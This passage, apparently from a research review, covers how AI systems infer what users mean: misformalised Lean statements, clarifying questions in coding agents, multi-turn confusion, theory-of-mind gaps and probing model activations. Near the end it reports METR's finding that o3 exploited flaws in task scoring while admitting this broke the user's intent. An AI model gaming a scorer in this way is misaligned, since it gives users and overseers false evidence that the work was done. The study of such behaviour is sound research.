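About 87% of these mistakes were translation errors that had little to do with unstated intentions. The original text was explicit, but the person or program translating it left out a condition, misplaced a bracket or didn't account for Lean counting 0 as a natural number. The 23 cases in the middle row are closest to implicature. In one, the mathematician Ben Green asked a question about sets of numbers up to N. Mathematicians understand from the context that he wanted an answer for large N, but a Lean version must state that condition.

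The figures may be lopsided partly because some mistakes are easier to catch than others. A Lean expert can correct a faulty translation by comparing it with the source text, but correcting an error in the source takes someone who knows the subject and suspects the text is wrong. Mistakes about intent could therefore be more common among undiscovered errors than among known ones.

The best figure for the rate of misformalisation comes from an audit of 100 statements in the collection, which found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven differed slightly from the original but were at least as hard to prove, four were impossible to prove as stated, and three were weaker than intended. Only those last three could have given a system credit for solving an easier problem. The audit excluded open conjectures. Half of its statements were solved research problems, and most of the rest were simple tests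 or background results, so the rate for unsolved problems might well be higher.

Other evidence looks more reassuring. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini writes Lean proofs and revises them in response to Lean's error messages. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran the system on 492 open questions that Gemini had translated into Lean from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. As a safeguard, the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms of its sequence. It proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly formalised.

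Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS OPEN*, takes Tsoukalas and colleagues to mean that reviewers checked 44 solved conjectures and found no mistakes. But their wording would also fit a review that discarded some faulty cases before arriving at 44. Questions about integer sequences are also easier to translate than most, because they usually involve only whole numbers and elementary operations.

Adamczewski gave the same 492 statements to general-purpose language models with a few simple tools, and Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 147 of them. He didn't recheck the translations, and he thinks some are probably wrong and that the wrong ones are probably easier to settle. If so, formal systems are subject to the same selection effect as Aletheia, and mistranslated statements will be more common among the solved problems than among all 492.

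### Proofs that reveal a faulty question

The kernel can't detect a faulty statement, but a person who examines an unexpected proof often finds one. The *Formal Conjectures* maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind prover, on the whole collection. When they inspect its proofs and disproofs by hand, they mainly find misformalisations.

AlphaProof Nexus's proofs revealed ambiguous wording in two Erdős problems. Problem 125 concerns the density of a set of numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. If that share approaches a fixed value as one counts higher, that value is the natural density. If it keeps swinging between, say, 1/3 and 1/2, the set has no natural density, but it has a lower density of 1/3 and an upper density of 1/2. The original wording specified only "density", and the system found a proof for natural density. It did the same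 for part of problem 741. People then amended problem 125 to lower density and problem 741 to upper density, and the system solved the amended versions too.

The correction changed the result more for a problem from Green's list. The problem is whether two collections of functions are the same, and AlphaProof Nexus solved it for functions whose values are real numbers. Green then told the researchers that he had meant complex numbers. The system couldn't immediately prove that version. A numerical search suggested a counterexample, which the researchers stated formally, and AlphaProof Nexus proved that it worked. *h1* (2026) describes a newer prover that settled eight targets from *Formal Conjectures*, two of them only after corrections to their statements.

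Trying to write a formal statement can expose the gap even without a proof. Problem 978 was originally to determine whether a certain polynomial takes infinitely many values that no high power of a prime divides. People who tried to state this in Lean found that it needed extra conditions, which Erdős hadn't specified. Their attempts didn't establish what he meant, but the website now includes the conditions.

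### Comparing the prose agent with the formal system

Aletheia and AlphaProof Nexus seem natural to compare because both run on Gemini models and both attempted Erdős problems. AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 it tried, and after each solution, experts on the team confirmed that the Lean statement captured the original conjecture. Compared with Aletheia's 50 misses, this might suggest that the formal system understood the problems better.

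But people had already done much of the interpreting for AlphaProof Nexus. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* had chosen a reading of each problem, written it in Lean and reviewed it, and they corrected the density problems after the system's first proofs. Aletheia started from problem statements in prose, without the site's conventions, and its 50 misses stayed in the results. The two studies also used different problems, budgets and versions of Gemini. None of the studies here ran both kinds of system on the same problems under equal conditions. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give both systems the same prose statements and have the formal system formalise them itself.

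The studies show that working in natural language doesn't by itself ensure that a system answers the intended problem. Aletheia read the problems, reasoned and checked its answers in prose, and 50 valid answers to unintended problems still got through. A formal check wouldn't have stopped them, because if somebody had translated the same 50 readings and their proofs into Lean, its kernel would have accepted every one. Feng and colleagues likewise argue that an expert still has to judge whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended problem.

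A formal statement makes the chosen reading easier to inspect, particularly if people agree on it before anyone has a proof. When a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomials, was reported in 2026, *Formal Conjectures* already contained a statement of the conjecture. A formal proof using that statement confirmed the result, so nobody had to wonder whether someone had adjusted the statement to fit the proof. Two readers of a prose proof can take "density" or "convolution" in different senses and still agree that the proof is correct.

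## Does being able to ask the user help?

GPT-5.2 Pro extended its argument on Erdős problem 728 within a day of learning which version people wanted. A system that can ask questions could request such information instead of waiting for someone to volunteer it. An answer gives the system more information, whereas training on dialogue might help it infer more from the same request. A system that is poor at inferring what people mean can still use an answer, and even a very good one may need it, because it can't tell from the words "Delete old documents" whether the user has finished with last year's tax folder.

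The two benefits overlap, since it takes some insight to ask a good question. A system that never considers backups won't ask about them.

### When is a question worth asking?

Questions interrupt people, and some work has to wait for the answer. A sensible rule is to ask when the expected loss from a wrong guess exceeds the cost of the question. If p is the probability that the system's best reading of a request is right, L is the loss if it is wrong and c is the cost of asking, the system should ask when

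(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that acting on a wrong reading of a request loses 10 points and asking a question loses 2. If the system gives its reading a probability of 0.7, the expected loss from acting is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it should ask. At 0.9 the expected loss is only 1, so it should act. The break-even point is 0.8. If acting on a wrong reading would lose 100 points instead, because it might destroy the only copy of a thesis, the break-even point rises to 0.98, and the system should ask even when it is fairly sure.

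The rule assumes that the user's answer always makes clear what they want. If users could answer only half the time, asking at p = 0.7 would reduce the expected loss by 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the loss from asking. The system also needs an accurate p. A system that is right 70% of the time but 95% confident will calculate an expected loss of 0.5 and act without asking.

*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this way of valuing questions to the value-of-information analysis that Howard published in 1966 and that Rao and Daumé applied to clarifying questions in 2018. Its own system looks things up instead of asking. For example, someone who asks where Lin Wei is may want to know whether she is free to talk. The system estimates how far the person's need goes beyond the literal question, and a higher estimate lets it look up more facts, such as whether she is busy. On 100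 questions of this kind in a simulated town, the method raised the score for covering unstated needs by a modest 0.07. The estimate helped the system decide whether to look up facts, but it was a poor guide to how useful they would be.

### Asking about incomplete software tasks

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much asking questions helps when a request leaves out important details. They used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Each report comes with tests that check whether a code change solves the problem, and human reviewers had judged that the report contains enough information. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary that kept the technical terms but dropped details such as code snippets and error messages. One summary described a method's failure on a certain kind of input but left out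 the method's name.

Six models then worked on the problems under three conditions:

- **Complete:** the agent received the full report and the developers' discussion of it, and could not ask anything.
- **Vague:** the agent received only the summary and could not ask anything.
- **Vague with questions:** the agent received the summary and had to question a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user, with access to the full report, the discussion and the names of the files that needed changing. If it couldn't find the answer there, it said it didn't have the information.

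All six models solved significantly more problems when they asked questions than when they had only the summary, with a relative gain of up to 74%. They still solved significantly fewer than when they had the complete report. When it asked questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

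Asking the user would probably help less with ordinary requests. GPT-4o was prompted to make the summaries too abstract for an agent to solve the problem from them, while naturally vague reports tend to keep more technical detail. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may also be less cooperative than the simulated one.

Some of the answers gave the location of the bug, which is a fact about the code and not about what the user wanted. Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems for which it obtained the names of the files to change, and 38% of the others. The agent chose when to ask for the names, so the two groups of problems may have differed in other ways.

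The number of questions mattered less than their quality. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per problem and Sonnet 4 roughly four, but they got similar amounts of information from the answers. The Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Llama asked fewer than three questions, often very general ones, such as whether there were any known workarounds.

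In that experiment, the prompt made the agents ask questions. In another, agents received either a complete report or a vague one and decided for themselves whether to ask any. The table shows how often they asked when the prompt only allowed questions and when it strongly encouraged asking.

| Model | Allowed: vague report (%) | Allowed: complete report (%) | Encouraged: vague report (%) | Encouraged: complete report (%) |
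|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 8 | 82 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 46 | 94 | 93 |

When encouraged to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly everything, which is no better evidence that it noticed missing information than Qwen's failure to ask. DeepSeek asked less when the prompt pressed it to ask more. Only the Sonnet models distinguished the two kinds of report well, and Sonnet 3.5 did best with a moderately encouraging prompt. Most of these models therefore could not reliably judge when they needed help, even though the summaries obviously lacked detail. Current models may do better, since all six are now old and the newest Claude model was much better at this than Haiku 3.5.

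### Which questions help?

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing information matters most. From 112 badly underspecified reports, they identified six kinds of missing information, including error information, expected behaviour and details of how to implement a solution. They then used GPT-5 to remove selected kinds from complete reports. An agent's success rate was 23.7% on 700 of these versions and 43.8% with the full reports.

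They estimated how much each kind of information contributed using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among several factors. Error information scored 0.183, implementation details 0.098 and expected behaviour 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so this order is tentative. If it holds, expected behaviour, the category closest to intent, mattered less than clues about what had gone wrong, and much of the value of asking comes from facts that the user happens to have.

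They also argue that the details people most often leave out are not the ones that matter most, but their figures conflict. In one place, 65% of the reports lack error information and 33% lack expected behaviour. Elsewhere, the two numbers are reversed. If the first version is right, error information is both the most valuable kind and the one most often missing.

A question also helps only if the user can answer it. People can usually say which version of Python they have, but not which version would be optimal. The answerable questions tended to ask for something concrete that the user could observe or copy, such as an error message. Asking more questions did not steadily raise the success rate, and users could answer a smaller share of them as the number grew.

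The researchers trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask better questions. It earned rewards for questions that the report had not already answered, that varied, that the user could answer and that sought the more valuable kinds of information. They tested it on 250 vague reports, with the same separate agent writing the code each time:

| Who asked the questions | Problems solved (%) | Average number of questions |
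|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete report | 41.6 | – |

Because the coding agent never changed, the gains came from better information, not from the agent getting better at reading requests. CLARITI's questions recovered three-quarters of the performance lost to missing details. It solved only three more problems than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it places less burden on the user.

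Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate was only 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions. That may be true, but something else probably contributed, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano's questions led to a success rate of 29.6% with the same 34% share.

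### How conversation can make results worse

In *Ambig-SWE*, a vague request followed by questions led to worse results than a complete report. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop in performance when users gave every necessary detail but spread them over several messages.

The researchers split 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds the other facts one message at a time. A simulated user revealed the pieces in an order that suited the conversation, and the model could reply with an answer or a question.

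Fifteen models did 39% worse on average, in relative terms, when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages. When they received all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions lost little information. The two models tested with different numbers of messages did worse even when the instruction was split across only two.

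The models could often still do the tasks, but their results became erratic. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. The 90th percentile of the scores, which stands for a good run, fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. They give four explanations:

- The models proposed full solutions too early and filled the gaps with assumptions.
- They then relied too much on their own earlier answers.
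- They gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected those in between.
- They wrote long replies, which introduced further assumptions.

A model that is told about the 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60 might answer three hours, then fail to correct this to five when it is told about the melting. Repeating all the details in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, well short of the 93% it reached with complete instructions. Translation was an exception, with no real loss, probably because a model can translate each new sentence without revising the earlier ones.

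Newer models also have this problem. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of these tasks and tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4% when the details arrived over several turns, though some models lost little or no accuracy on code. When the database tasks were split across turns, five models of very different strength all scored between 42% and 43%, which suggests that part of the drop comes from the tasks themselves.

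These experiments compare a conversation with a complete instruction, so they don't show that a user with a vague request should avoid conversation. *Ambig-SWE* compared asking with not asking when the request was vague, and asking helped. Timing may also matter, because the software agents usually got their answers before starting work, whereas the models that got lost had often committed to a solution before they had all the details.

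### When users change their minds

Real users also change what they want. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulated users who revealed details gradually, revised them (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York) or switched to a related task (booking a table after finding a restaurant). They built each conversation backwards from an existing test problem, so the final request always matched that problem and they could check the result against its answer or tests. The table shows the results for GPT 5.5, one of nine models they tested. Each kind of change occurred twice.

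| What happened in the conversation | Maths (%) | Database queries (%) | Web search (%) | Software (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complete message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Tack and colleagues describe switching as consistently the hardest change. For GPT 5.5, it was the hardest in maths and database queries, but gradual disclosure reduced performance more in web search. The software scores come from only 50 problems, so the fall from 86% to 80% is a difference of three problems. Three other models, GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3, scored zero on software when all three changes occurred. GPT 5.1, at least, did so because it used up its permitted actions, mostly on searching the code,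 so its score is weak evidence of how well it understood what the user wanted.

Scores fell partly because the models lost track of what the user wanted. When asked to state the user's current goal in the maths conversations, GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time after two new details but only 82% after two switches. Reminding GPT 5.5 of the current goal and all its conditions at every turn raised its score on switched database tasks from 65% to 75%, still below the original 80%.

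Even a change that the user rejects can cause errors. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a customer buying four bags considers buying two, then decides to keep four. The right total is still $300, but a model may give the price for two. Across their tasks, such exchanges lowered average accuracy from 55.4% to 47.4%. Extra messages that clarified a requirement without changing it lowered accuracy to 51.0%. Accuracy also fell, from 91.7% to 84.2%, when the rejected idea appeared within a single message. Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in force. Training aimed at this problem raised the accuracy of four smaller models by about 11 points.

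Clarifying questions might carry the same risk. A system that asks "Shall I keep the oldest entry or the newest?" puts an option into the conversation that the user will reject, although Chen and colleagues tested only proposals made by the user. In the rule for asking, any such risk adds to the penalty for a question. If there is a 15% chance that the exchange leads the system to a result with a penalty of 10, the penalty for asking rises from 2 to 3.5, and a system with a confidence of 0.7 should no longer ask.

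### Asking by showing examples

A system can ask a question without using ordinary language. Suppose a program synthesiser has two candidate programs for removing duplicates from a customer list, one that keeps the oldest entry and one that keeps the newest. It can run both, find a customer for whom the results differ, and ask the user which of the two addresses to keep. The system doesn't need to understand the user to find such an example, and the answer shows which of the two programs the user wants.

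Vijayvargiya and colleagues mention two approaches of this kind. Lahiri and colleagues (2023) generate test cases for the user to approve before the system writes the program, and Fakhoury and colleagues (2024) use the user's feedback to rank candidate programs. Without giving figures, Vijayvargiya and colleagues call these methods effective but warn that they can burden users. The experiment with the pragmatic robot can't show how much such feedback helps, because the literal robot received it too.

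The user has to answer far fewer questions if the system can already tell which few programs are likely. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining programs, three answers are enough to choose among eight, but the robot's 17,976 possible programs could take 15. At a loss of 2 each, those 15 answers add up to 30, three times the loss from a wrong guess in the earlier example.

Showing users examples can also reveal wishes they have never put into words. Someone who would say yes to "Shall I delete your old documents?" might stop if the list showed a thesis marked "no other copy." But users can choose only among the options the system offers. If it asks which of two addresses on a customer list to keep, and they belong to a father and son with the same name, neither choice is right, and the user needs a way to say so.

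## Does a system that recognises the intent act on it?

A user's answer to a question helps only if the system then acts on it. In the experiment by Yerukola and colleagues, Mistral's model often replied to the literal remark even after they had told it what the speaker meant. If other systems do the same, a correct description of what the user wants is weaker evidence than it seems that the system will act on it. The remedy depends on whether the model can't turn an intention into an action or can but pursues something else.

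### Explaining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. The paper names this combination after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. A person who can explain the scheme can normally write a verse that follows it.

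Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a short exam can test people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write every haiku wrongly, so either task exposes the mistake. They call a small set of questions a keystone if any person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. A model with potemkin understanding answers every keystone question correctly but still misinterprets the concept, so its score on an exam written for people overstates its understanding.

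Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then had each model use the concepts it had defined correctly. When the task was to produce an example under certain constraints, or to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, the models failed 40% of the time. When the task was to decide whether an example fitted, they were wrong about 27.5% of the time. The published rate for that task is 0.55 because guessing would get half of the questions wrong, and the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 equal to chance.

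There is no measured human score to compare these rates with. Instead, Mancoridis and colleagues rely on examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for rhymes but less so for psychological biases. For those, experts labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might still disagree with an expert about whether a particular post shows it.

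Another of their tests doesn't use outside labels. A model writes either an example of a concept or a deliberate non-example, then judges in a separate query whether what it wrote is an example. After the scores are halved to undo the same doubling, GPT-4o disagreed with itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, about 1.5%. So not all language models are this inconsistent, though a consistent model can still be wrong.

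None of these tasks involves a user's wishes, but an assistant has to take a similar step whenever it acts on a request. For example, it might correctly state that the user wants to keep any document that has no backup, but it would then have to apply that description to four hundred files, one at a time.

### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in reasoning about other people. In one of its two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model answers three separate questions: whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. The story never states what Mary knows, so the model has to work out that she can't see into a closed can.

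Language models wrote 3,600 such stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, which they added in a later revision. They also gave three of the models a reminder of the first question and the model's own answer to it. Guessing would score 50% on every question.

| Model | Awareness (%) | Behaviour (%) | Behaviour with reminder (%) | Judgment (%) | Judgment with reminder (%) |
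|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 96.9 | 24.9 | 84.1 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | – | 59.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | – | 65.8 | – |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | – | 40.0 | – |

A score of 10% can't come from guessing. The models seem to have judged Mary as if she had the same information they did. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour, knowing or suspecting there was a snake, would keep away and call animal control. Nothing in the story gives the neighbour reason to suspect a snake.

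The design probably exaggerates the gap, however. The main character is unaware in every story, so the right answer to the first question is always no, and the right answer to the third is always that the action was reasonable. A model that tends to answer in the negative would do well on the first and badly on the third without considering what anyone knows. This tendency might explain why a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 91.8% on awareness and the 3-billion-parameter version only 62.1%. A model could also take "Was that reasonable?" to mean "Did that turn out well?", and buying mouldy chips turns out badly. The behaviour question is better evidence because it offers a choice between two actions, and GPT-5 still scored 34 points lower on it than on awareness.

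The reminder only repeated what the models had just said, but it helped a great deal. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference, leaving GPT-4o at 47.3% on behaviour, slightly below where it started. Telling the models to think step by step raised GPT-4o's score to 62.8% but didn't help Llama. The models benefited from being reminded of the specific fact about Mary and from the hint that it was relevant.

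### A missing ability or unused knowledge?

If a reminder closes the gap, the model may have had the ability all along, or it may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) tested these explanations against each other in three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

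On the SimpleToM stories, Llama 3.1 8B recognised what the characters knew 99.4% of the time and predicted their behaviour 28.9% of the time. (Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the numbers depend on how one puts the questions and scores the answers. The gap is large either way.) Saxena and colleagues then tried several kinds of help:

| Help given to Llama 3.1 8B | Behaviour predicted correctly (%) |
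|---|---|
| None | 28.9 |
| Brief extra training on an answered question from a similar story | 37.1 |
| Reminder of what the character knows | 63.2 |
| The answered question placed in the prompt | 66.0 |
| Reminder and extra training | 69.7 |

Much of the lost performance was therefore recoverable, and most of it without changing the model. But the answered question that raised behaviour prediction to 66.0% also lowered accuracy on the judgment questions from 26.2% to 14.0%. If it had only prompted the model to use what it knew about the character, both scores should have risen. Some of the gain in behaviour prediction may instead have come from the model copying the pattern of the sample answer, which Saxena and colleagues say their experiments don't rule out.

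Help had less effect on a harder benchmark, in which people's beliefs and feelings change over a series of scenes. Even when the prompt included a table of the correct mental states, the three models answered only 42.2%, 22.0% and 14.5% of the questions correctly, with seven or eight options for each, so a lack of information can't explain those errors. Saxena and colleagues don't choose between their two explanations, and they note that the gap may be different in much larger models. The gap also varied across their own tests. It was under 9 points for every model on one benchmark, and on the one with changing mental states, Qwen did better at applying its knowledge than at stating it.

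Reasoning about Mary differs from serving a user, but requests can require the same kind of inference. For example, someone who asks an assistant to delete files may not know that the backup failed last week. If the assistant has seen the error message, it needs to realise that the user hasn't, and to predict that they would have asked for something else if they had.

### Looking for the wish inside the model

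The studies above all rely on a model's replies. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for the user's intention in a model's internal activity and compared it with the reply. The study, a July 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, used small open models.

Each test message shares something the sender has made. It has two versions, which open differently but end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In the opening, the sender either says they are proud of the object, because they want recognition, or asks the reader to be blunt about its flaws, because they want criticism. Kwon wrote eight openings for each wish and combined them with 60 objects.

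A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to test whether a piece of information can be read from it. Kwon recorded the activity of Qwen2.5 3B just before it replied to each of 120 messages. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of openings and tested it on messages with the eighth, which it had not seen. In one of the model's later layers, its accuracy was 1.00. A baseline that used only the words in the messages scored 0.48, about the same as guessing, so the probe wasn't relying on vocabulary shared between the openings.

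The replies were less reliable. When the sender wanted recognition, the model gave it in only 65% of cases, and in the rest it gave unrequested feedback. The activity in a layer is a list of numbers, and the probe's weights define a direction from "wants criticism" to "wants recognition". To strengthen the internal signal, Kwon shifted the activity towards recognition while the model wrote its reply, which raised the rate to 98%. Kwon and two other raters, who didn't know which replies came from which condition, confirmed the effect on a smaller sample.

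The results for the six models were mixed:

| Model | Wish honoured by default | With the signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The probe scored 1.00 on all six, but only the first three had a clear gap between what the probe detected and what the model did. Kwon also ran the probe on the base versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and it scored 0.99 on both. Chat-tuning therefore didn't create the information in these models. It may have created the tendency to offer feedback, but Kwon measured replies only in the tuned versions.

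A perfect probe score is not very impressive here, because the sender has just said what they want and any model that reads text should carry that forward for a sentence or two. In Kwon's harder version, the sender doesn't state the wish. A birthday present for the sender's mother suggests a wish for recognition, and something for a portfolio suggests a wish for criticism. The probe scored between 0.87 and 0.95 on these messages, against 0.65 for the words alone. Birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so Kwon checked whether the probe was only detecting tone by training it on warm messages and testing it on neutral ones. It scored 0.83 on Qwen2.5 3B but only 0.63 on Llama, which is weak evidence that Llama inferred the wish and didn't just register the mood.

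It is also uncertain whether the push acted on the wish itself. It worked in layer 30 of Qwen2.5 3B but not in layer 24, where the probe scored highest, so Kwon describes the effective direction only as closely tied to the information the probe reads. When Kwon applied the same push to messages from users who asked for blunt criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from about 0.8 to about 0.1 in the two smaller Qwen models. The push could have made the model treat every user as wanting recognition, but it could equally have just suppressed feedback. Kwon argues against the second explanation because the direction has little in common with one fitted to feedback in the replies, but concedes that the comparison is noisy. For a different pair of wishes, to have a difficulty heard or to have it solved, random pushes changed the replies as much as the learned one did.

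An ordinary instruction stating the person's wish raised the rate to 0.93, almost as high as the push did. A vague instruction to consider what the person is looking for lowered it from 0.65 to 0.45. Kwon suggests that the model treated the vague instruction as permission to help. As with Mary's chips, only the specific information helped.

### How often do agents meet unstated requirements?

In a birdhouse message, the user has one wish, and there is one obvious way for a system to fail to meet it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's February 2026 test is closer to real work. Its 205 scenarios cover unstated goals, irreversible damage, privacy and the needs of disabled users. For example, someone who asks an agent to forward a project's emails to a new supplier expects it to leave out the internal comments about pricing.

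GPT-5.2-pro had the highest pass rate of the 16 models, 48.3%, but this is weak evidence of everyday performance because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter favoured difficult scenarios. One AI model drafted a scenario and another attempted it. If the attempt succeeded, the first model made the scenario harder, for instance by adding a deadline or a step that depended on another, and the cycle continued until an attempt failed or the rounds ran out. Human reviewers then revised the drafts, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only those on which at least one leading model scored 70% or less and at least one scored 100%.

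The test keeps only requests on which the leading models differ, so a model's score doesn't show how often it handles hidden requirements overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 1,000 requests with a hidden requirement. Every leading model handles 900 of them, every model fails 50, and the models differ on the other 50. A model that passed 24 of those last 50 would score 48% on the test, although it had handled 92.4% of all the requests. If the models all handled 400 and all failed 550, a model with the same score would have handled only 42.4%.

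The score is also strict, since one missed requirement fails the whole scenario. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average. Researchers could search the agents' stated rationales for their actions to find out how often they recognise a requirement and then neglect it.

Scores from successive versions of the same model suggest that passing depends on more than inferring intent. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. The drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 more likely reflects a change in how much the model checks before it acts than a loss of half its ability to work out what people want, although these results can't confirm that. The selection rule doesn't explain the drop, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter name GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 among the models whose failures they used to choose scenarios, but not GPT-5.1.

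Labelbox, where they work, has since extended the comparison to 30 models. In the March 2026 version, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 53.2%, only about five points above the earlier best score. More reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 18.2% but lowered those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The table predates the strongest models of the following summer and autumn.

### When a model knows what the user wants and does something else

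An agent that overlooks a setting might only need a reminder. A model that knowingly departs from the user's intention has a different problem, which one could call unwillingness. Unwillingness here can mean, without implying anything about feelings, that the model is able to identify the intended result and could attempt it, but its training has made another result more likely.

The clearest case comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks by themselves. On one automatically scored programming task, OpenAI's o3 exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of writing the fast program the task called for. METR then asked it ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

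o3 didn't just answer "no" to anyone who sounded suspicious, because on some other tasks it reliably answered that its exploit was in line with what the user wanted. Those answers also suggest that the same model was sometimes mistaken about the intention and sometimes ignored it. However, asking the model afterwards can't establish what guided it at the time. OpenAI gave METR some evidence on this by sharing a set of o3's private reasoning. In the cases that METR's staff examined, the reasoning about exploits closely matched what the model had openly described in its output.

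METR contrasts o3 with an older program that learned to play a boat-racing game and found an unintended way to score. That program couldn't recognise this as cheating because it had no concept of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to play. METR concludes that o3 seems misaligned with the user's goals and that its problem isn't a lack of understanding. Training that rewards high scores will reinforce any behaviour that produces them, including exploits.

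METR added instructions to one task, telling o3 to solve it in the intended way or not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and most runs still included a plan to exploit the scoring. In Kwon's experiment, by contrast, stating the wish raised the share of replies that honoured it from 0.65 to 0.93. If a model can state an intention but still ignores it after a reminder, better inference of intentions probably won't fix the problem.

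o3 may still have used the exploits partly because it couldn't do some of the tasks well. The exploits were far more common on one set of tasks than on another, and METR attributes this partly to o3 being able to see the scoring code and possibly to the tasks being harder. But if o3 couldn't write a program fast enough to score well, it could have submitted a slower one. It may also have treated the tests as puzzles in which finding a loophole was part of the challenge. The exploits were rare on METR's broader set of tasks, where an earlier version of o3 used them in 0.7% of runs, although METR may have missed some.

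### Finishing the job and keeping within limits

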